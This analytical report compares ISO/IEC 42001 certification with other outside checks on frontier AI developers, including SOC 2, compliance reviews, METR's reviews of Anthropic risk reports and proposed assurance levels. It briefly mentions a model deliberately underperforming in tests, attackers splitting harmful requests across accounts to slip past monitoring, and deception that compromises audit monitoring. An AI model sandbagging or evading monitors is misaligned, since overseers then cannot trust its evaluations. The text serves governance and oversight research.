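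A developer could respond to this provision with a statement like xAI's, that its framework "references" ISO/IEC 42001, but the law does not name the standard or require a certificate. A certified developer could give a stronger answer by explaining which parts of its framework are inside the audited management system and what the auditors checked.

The same list requires a developer to describe separately its thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, its safeguards, its use of third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards, and how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. This suggests that the legislature did not expect conformity with an international standard to cover all of these subjects.

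SB 53 could make a certificate slightly risky to advertise. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer could safely announce that its AI management system is certified, but it might violate the law if it cited the certificate as proof that its models could not contribute to a catastrophe.

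### Colorado's lost defence

Colorado's original AI Act, SB 24-205, came closest to rewarding companies for following ISO/IEC 42001. Dhiman reports that the law named the standard, alongside NIST's risk management framework, as a basis for an affirmative defence. The law addressed algorithmic discrimination, such as a lender's software unfairly rejecting applicants of one ethnicity.

The defence required the lender to follow a framework, and also to discover the violation itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and correct it. Because it was an affirmative defence, the lender had to prove all of this. The EU's presumption is more generous, since the authority has to prove that something is wrong.

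Colorado repealed and replaced the law in 2026, so companies can no longer rely on that defence. Dhiman does not mention a similar protection in the replacement statute, but that is only weak evidence that none exists.

Even while the defence was law, it would have had little to do with catastrophic risk. It rewarded companies for finding and fixing a mistake, which makes sense for a lender that can reconsider applications it wrongly refused, but a developer cannot undo a pandemic that its model helped cause after an internal review.

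### Following the standard without a certificate

Laws that refer to standards usually refer to following them rather than holding a certificate. Colorado's original defence depended on compliance with a framework. The EU's presumption depends on conformity with the harmonised standard, so a company could claim it without a certificate. A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 without an outside audit can also build up useful evidence, since the standard's introduction says only that an organisation that conforms "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability".

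A certificate makes such a claim easier to believe if its scope includes the system in dispute. But a certificate from March would not show what the lender's staff did in October, and a court could give more weight to the lender's own dated records.

| Provision | Harm it addresses | What following ISO/IEC 42001 can contribute | Legal effect of a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights | Records and procedures that meet some requirements | No presumption of conformity |
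| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risks, including weapons and loss of control | Evidence on roles and resources | No presumption of conformity |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | An international standard to discuss in the framework | None specified |
| Colorado's original law, now repealed | Algorithmic discrimination | Part of an affirmative defence | Evidence of compliance at most |

Under these provisions, a certificate is most useful for ordinary harms such as discrimination, where it can support a company's account of how it manages its systems. None of the provisions accepts a certificate as proof that safeguards against catastrophe are adequate. The two that deal with catastrophic risk also require a developer to explain its own thresholds.

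Legislators might ignore a certificate for reasons unrelated to its quality. The EU wanted standards written around its own law, and probably would have even if ISO/IEC 42001 had been much stricter. Its refusal to grant a presumption of conformity is therefore weak evidence that certified companies are badly run. The Joint Research Centre's reasons matter more than the refusal, because a company that manages risks to its own objectives can leave other people exposed to harm in any jurisdiction.

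## Audits that test whether safeguards are adequate

The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 both require a developer to explain how it decides which catastrophic risks are acceptable. Someone then has to judge whether the explanation is adequate, but the rules for certification auditors don't assign them that task. A few outside reviewers have started to make these judgments for particular models and risks.

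### Five kinds of outside check

ISO/IEC 42001 certification is one of several outside checks that a developer can pay for or permit. These checks differ in what they assess and in who decides whether the results are good enough.

| Kind of check | Question | Who sets the criteria | Usual access | What outsiders see | Strongest claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Does the management system conform, and can it meet the developer's objectives? | ISO and IEC set the requirements; the developer sets its objectives and risk criteria | Documents, interviews and sampled records | The certificate and its scope | The process can meet the developer's own objectives |
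| SOC 2 report | Do the company's security controls meet the criteria? | The American accountants' institute, AICPA; the company designs the controls | Records, interviews and tests of controls | Usually nothing, though customers can read the report in confidence | Staff follow the security controls, and the controls meet the company's security commitments |
| Review of compliance with a safety framework | Did the developer keep its promises? | The developer | From public documents to technical systems | From nothing to a detailed report | Staff follow the process |
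| Review of a risk report | Does the evidence support the developer's conclusion about risk? | The developer makes the argument; the reviewer decides what would be convincing | The unredacted report and some internal material | The reviewer's written opinion | Safeguards are adequate against the risks reviewed |
| Independent testing of a model | What can the model do, and do its safeguards hold? | Mostly the tester | Usually the same access as a customer, sometimes more | Often a short summary by the developer | Particular safeguards are inadequate, or survived a particular attack |

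A SOC 2 report can give readers more information than a certificate does. For the fuller version, Type 2, auditors examine how controls worked over a period of months and list each test and any exceptions they found. A bank that signs a confidentiality agreement can therefore see what the auditors did. But the report covers security and related matters such as privacy, so it has little to do with what a model will help its users do.

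Suppose all five kinds of checker examined Birch, the hypothetical developer that releases a model able to help novices with biological weapons and relies on monitoring to catch them. Certification auditors would confirm that the monitoring runs as planned. SOC 2 auditors might check that former employees lose their passwords promptly, which makes theft of the model less likely but doesn't stop a customer from using it to seek a pathogen. A compliance reviewer would find that Birch's framework allows the release. Someone reviewing Birch's risk report could object that the monitoring data do not justify a rating of "low", and a tester could pose as a customer and count how many dangerous requests get through. Either could contradict Birch's view that the risk is acceptable.

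Testing is better at exposing bad safeguards than at confirming good ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may be capable of worse behaviour than any that testers find. It also reports that testers usually have a few weeks at most, and often only days. Even so, government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, have found problems that developers fixed before release.

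### Compliance with a developer's own framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether a company follows its framework. In an adequacy review, the outsider also considers whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, are enough to control the risk.

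Homewood and colleagues describe compliance reviews that range from "minimalist" to "comprehensive". In a minimalist review, the reviewer looks at documents such as public statements and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. An outsider would probably learn less from that than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In a comprehensive review, reviewers turn the framework into a detailed list of controls, interview staff and examine technical systems. The company publishes a summary and delays certain work until it complies in key areas.

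Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to commissioning a compliance review about once a year. The review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it would give outsiders much the same kind of evidence as a certificate, but about the policy that matters most for catastrophic risk.

In a review of its own first year under the policy, Anthropic found four shortfalls, which illustrates how much such a check can catch (Anthropic, 2026). The company had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk.

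A compliance reviewer could find the missed deadline by comparing two dates. The weak technique matters more, because a test that fails to draw out a dangerous ability can make a model look safer than it is, but only a reviewer who understood the test would notice. Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by extending the evaluation interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That may well have been sensible, but it also meant that evaluations completed after four months, previously a breach, would now comply.

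Letting reviewers in also carries risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. But they also cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's arguments in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe (METR, 2025). Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of the report, along with other materials, and METR agreed with this assessment. Because METR had seen the redacted passages, it could also comment publicly on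 whether Anthropic had good reason to redact them.

A later review is more revealing because METR rejected Anthropic's argument. METR (2026) examined one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, on whether its models could automate research and development. The worry is that a model that can do this could speed up work on weapons or on AI itself too quickly for anyone to respond. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very low. METR again received non-public material.

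Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, because it had too few respondents, coarse answer options and poor framing, and because METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. To see why the number of respondents matters, suppose a company asked 20 randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace them, and all 20 said no. At the usual 95% confidence level, as many as 14% of the whole staff might still say yes.

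METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". A careful certification auditor might have caught that mistake by comparing the summary with the survey forms, but would have been much less likely to raise METR's main objection to the reasoning, which was that a model could substantially speed up AI research, and so add to the danger, well before it could fully automate the work.

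METR concluded that the evidence in the report was "inadequate to establish" the report's conclusion, and that it would probably have disagreed based on this evidence alone. But it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It is useful for an outsider to know both whether a risk is low and whether the developer has shown that it is low. A certification decision can't express this distinction, because the developer either gets the certificate or does not.

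The review covered only one section of the report, so it provides no evidence about other subjects, such as Anthropic's protections against biological weapons. Some of the evidence that persuaded METR became available only after the model's release, too late to inform the release decision. METR also depended on Anthropic for the internal material. Still, it published its criticisms and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

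Anthropic's rules for such reviews now require reviewers to have no financial interest in the company and to be approved by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic. Reviewers receive the report with only legally necessary redactions and may publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information. However, Anthropic must commission a review only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report both covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and omits information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, and reviewers cannot overrule them.

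According to a commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. The company then took a more pessimistic view of the chemical and biological risk. An eleven-month gap can fit between two yearly surveillance audits, and an auditor who visited during it would have found it only by sampling the right records.

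A reviewer of the risk report might have missed the gap as well, because reviewers start from what the developer has written. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was somewhat reassured by Anthropic's candour, assuming the company was not leaving out the worst. Auditors could test that assumption only if they had the power to look for things the developer had not mentioned.

### The frontier AI auditing proposal

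Brundage and colleagues propose a system of audits that would eventually include this power. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against outside standards. The second task is necessary because a company might claim very little. If its only claim were "we thought about safety before deploying this system", an auditor could verify it and learn almost nothing.

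The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors have more access and rely less on claims they haven't verified.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; testing of several model versions, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems | $300,000–600,000 |
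| AAL-2 | Months; a partial view inside key systems, decision records, staff interviews | Negligence; policies that staff ignore; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas they did not sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models and the right to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
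| AAL-4 | Continuous; several audit teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's 2025 sabotage review among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if heavy investment began soon.

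An ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not correspond exactly to any level on this scale. It falls short of AAL-1 because the auditors do not have to test a model, but they do some of the work that the proposal reserves for AAL-2 when they examine release records and interview staff. If the developer shared the audit report, a frontier auditor could reuse that work and spend more time on the models.

Brundage and colleagues write that "one-off, static certifications are insufficient", because a new tool or a relaxed filter can make an accurate finding out of date within days. They consider conventional security checks, such as SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, to be mature, but checks on problems specific to AI, such as protecting model weights, to be much less developed.

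They also warn about "abstraction errors", in which auditors are right about what they examined but readers draw the wrong conclusion about the company. For example, auditors might correctly find that a developer controls its main chatbot well, even though its researchers use a more dangerous model with fewer restrictions. Many ISO/IEC 42001 certificates make this mistake easy because their scope statements list products and don't mention internal models.

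Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out this kind of assessment, including METR, so they have an interest in demand for it. The proposal shares some weaknesses with certification. Developers would probably pay their auditors at first, though the paper calls for progress on other payment arrangements by the end of 2026. It also calls for a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors under government-approved standards. Even with better access, auditors would still have no basis for deciding how much risk is too much.

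### Why adequacy is hard to judge

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a field without a stable scientific consensus. It notes that existing standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, mainly address narrow AI systems, which are built for specific tasks. Some of the problems it lists arise because developers fail to apply methods that experts agree on, and an auditor can fault a developer for that failure. Others arise because experts disagree, or because new safety practices conflict with established risk management. An auditor who criticised a developer on these would be taking a side in an unresolved debate.

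The most basic disagreement is about thresholds. Brundage and colleagues report that companies differ substantially over what makes a capability dangerous or a risk acceptable, and that evaluators often don't state their criteria for passing a test. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In its policy, it now asks for "a strong argument" that a risk is low, and acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is.

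Developers also disagree about what to compare a risk with. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing its own risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the policy also committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped the unconditional commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. Homewood and colleagues note that Meta and OpenAI also define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have released.

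Suppose an attacker could get the same help from a rival's model as from Birch's. Birch could argue that withdrawing its model would save almost nobody. But the rival could make the same argument, and then neither would withdraw. An auditor might find Birch's safeguards inadequate if they measured its risk in absolute terms, but pass them if they measured only the risk Birch added to the existing danger.

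Even with an agreed threshold, auditors would struggle to show that a rare harm falls below it. Suppose testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get weapons instructions from a model, and all fail. They can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If attackers made 10,000 similar attempts, around ten could still succeed. The calculation also assumes that attackers try the same things as testers, but a determined attacker will look for something the testers never tried.

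An organisation can estimate the probability of a disaster only if someone has thought of it. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. A risk register can therefore contain careful estimates for many scenarios but omit the most important one.

Experts also disagree about whether particular safeguards work. Birch's monitoring might catch every user who asks openly for a pathogen but miss an attacker who splits the request into innocent-looking questions and sends them from several accounts. Brundage and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated this tactic and attackers have used it. They add that outsiders have done little to test whether safeguards are sufficient against a clearly defined threat. A model might also deliberately underperform in tests, which would make a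 reassuring result misleading.

Outsiders can still judge adequacy. They can often recognise a bad argument, or break a weak safeguard, before they agree on how much risk is acceptable. METR, for example, did not need an exact probability to see that a small staff survey was poor evidence.

### Ways to strengthen the certificate

The easiest improvement would be to name the frontier safety framework in the certificate's scope, so that auditors could hold the developer to its promises about catastrophic risk. One objection is that the developer can rewrite those promises whenever it likes. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and an auditor who visits once a year could not have reviewed each one as it was issued. Developers might also write looser frameworks to avoid audit findings.

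Both problems are manageable. A certificate could name the version of the framework that auditors used, and the auditors could list any commitments the developer had weakened since the previous audit. Anthropic already publishes a record of its changes, so this would take little work. SB 53 already requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so an audit would increase their exposure only slightly and give them little extra reason to make looser promises. The certificate would become much better evidence that staff follow the framework, though not that the framework is adequate.

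Developers could also publish a summary of the audit and the statement of applicability (SoA), which would show any controls they had excluded. A useful summary would include how many days the auditors spent, which models and releases they sampled, how many major and minor nonconformities they found, and what the developer withheld from them.

Developers would object that publishing such documents could help thieves or competitors, and might make staff less open with auditors. The first worry seems exaggerated for an SoA, which can list controls and give reasons without describing how the controls work. For the summary, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company publish a shortened report and the auditor attest that it is fair. Staff might still be more guarded, but the summary need not identify anyone, and its main figures would be hard to use against an individual.

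A more ambitious option is to write a supplement to ISO/IEC 42001 for frontier developers, as the car industry did with IATF 16949, which adds automotive requirements to ISO 9001. ISO's rules don't allow a management-system standard to set limits on a product's performance, but an industry group could write a supplement that doesn't have to follow those rules.

Nobody has agreed on the limits, and a committee might settle on weak ones and then take years to revise them while models changed every few months. But a supplement could do a lot without a universal limit. It could require developers to test for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks before using a model internally, to write down which results would make them stop before they see any, to allow a safety margin, and to submit their safety argument to an outside reviewer. The EU's Code of Practice already contains some of these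 requirements. Certifiers would also need auditors who understand the tests, which the current rules do not clearly require.

Certifiers could also combine the certificate with a product certification scheme under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services. This would add laboratory tests of the model to the audit of the company's management system. Product testing has a long record in other industries. According to Brundage and colleagues, 22 billion products a year carry the mark of Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation.

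AI models are difficult to certify as products because developers keep changing them and their surrounding software, and the most dangerous versions may never go on sale. Product certification can also weaken over time. Before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the US aviation regulator had let Boeing itself certify 96% of the aircraft's parts. A scheme for AI would need independent laboratories. Each certificate would have to name the model version and safeguards it covers, and lapse if either changed materially. Experts have not yet agreed on what counts as a material change.

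Such a scheme could begin with modest claims. A laboratory might certify that skilled attackers with a stated budget and a month of access failed to get specified kinds of weapons help from one version of a model. For models that never go on sale, it could certify the process for testing them before internal use, since ISO/IEC 17065 covers processes as well as products. Neither certificate would show that a developer's overall risk is acceptable, but a regulator could order a repeat of the attack to see whether the safeguards still held.
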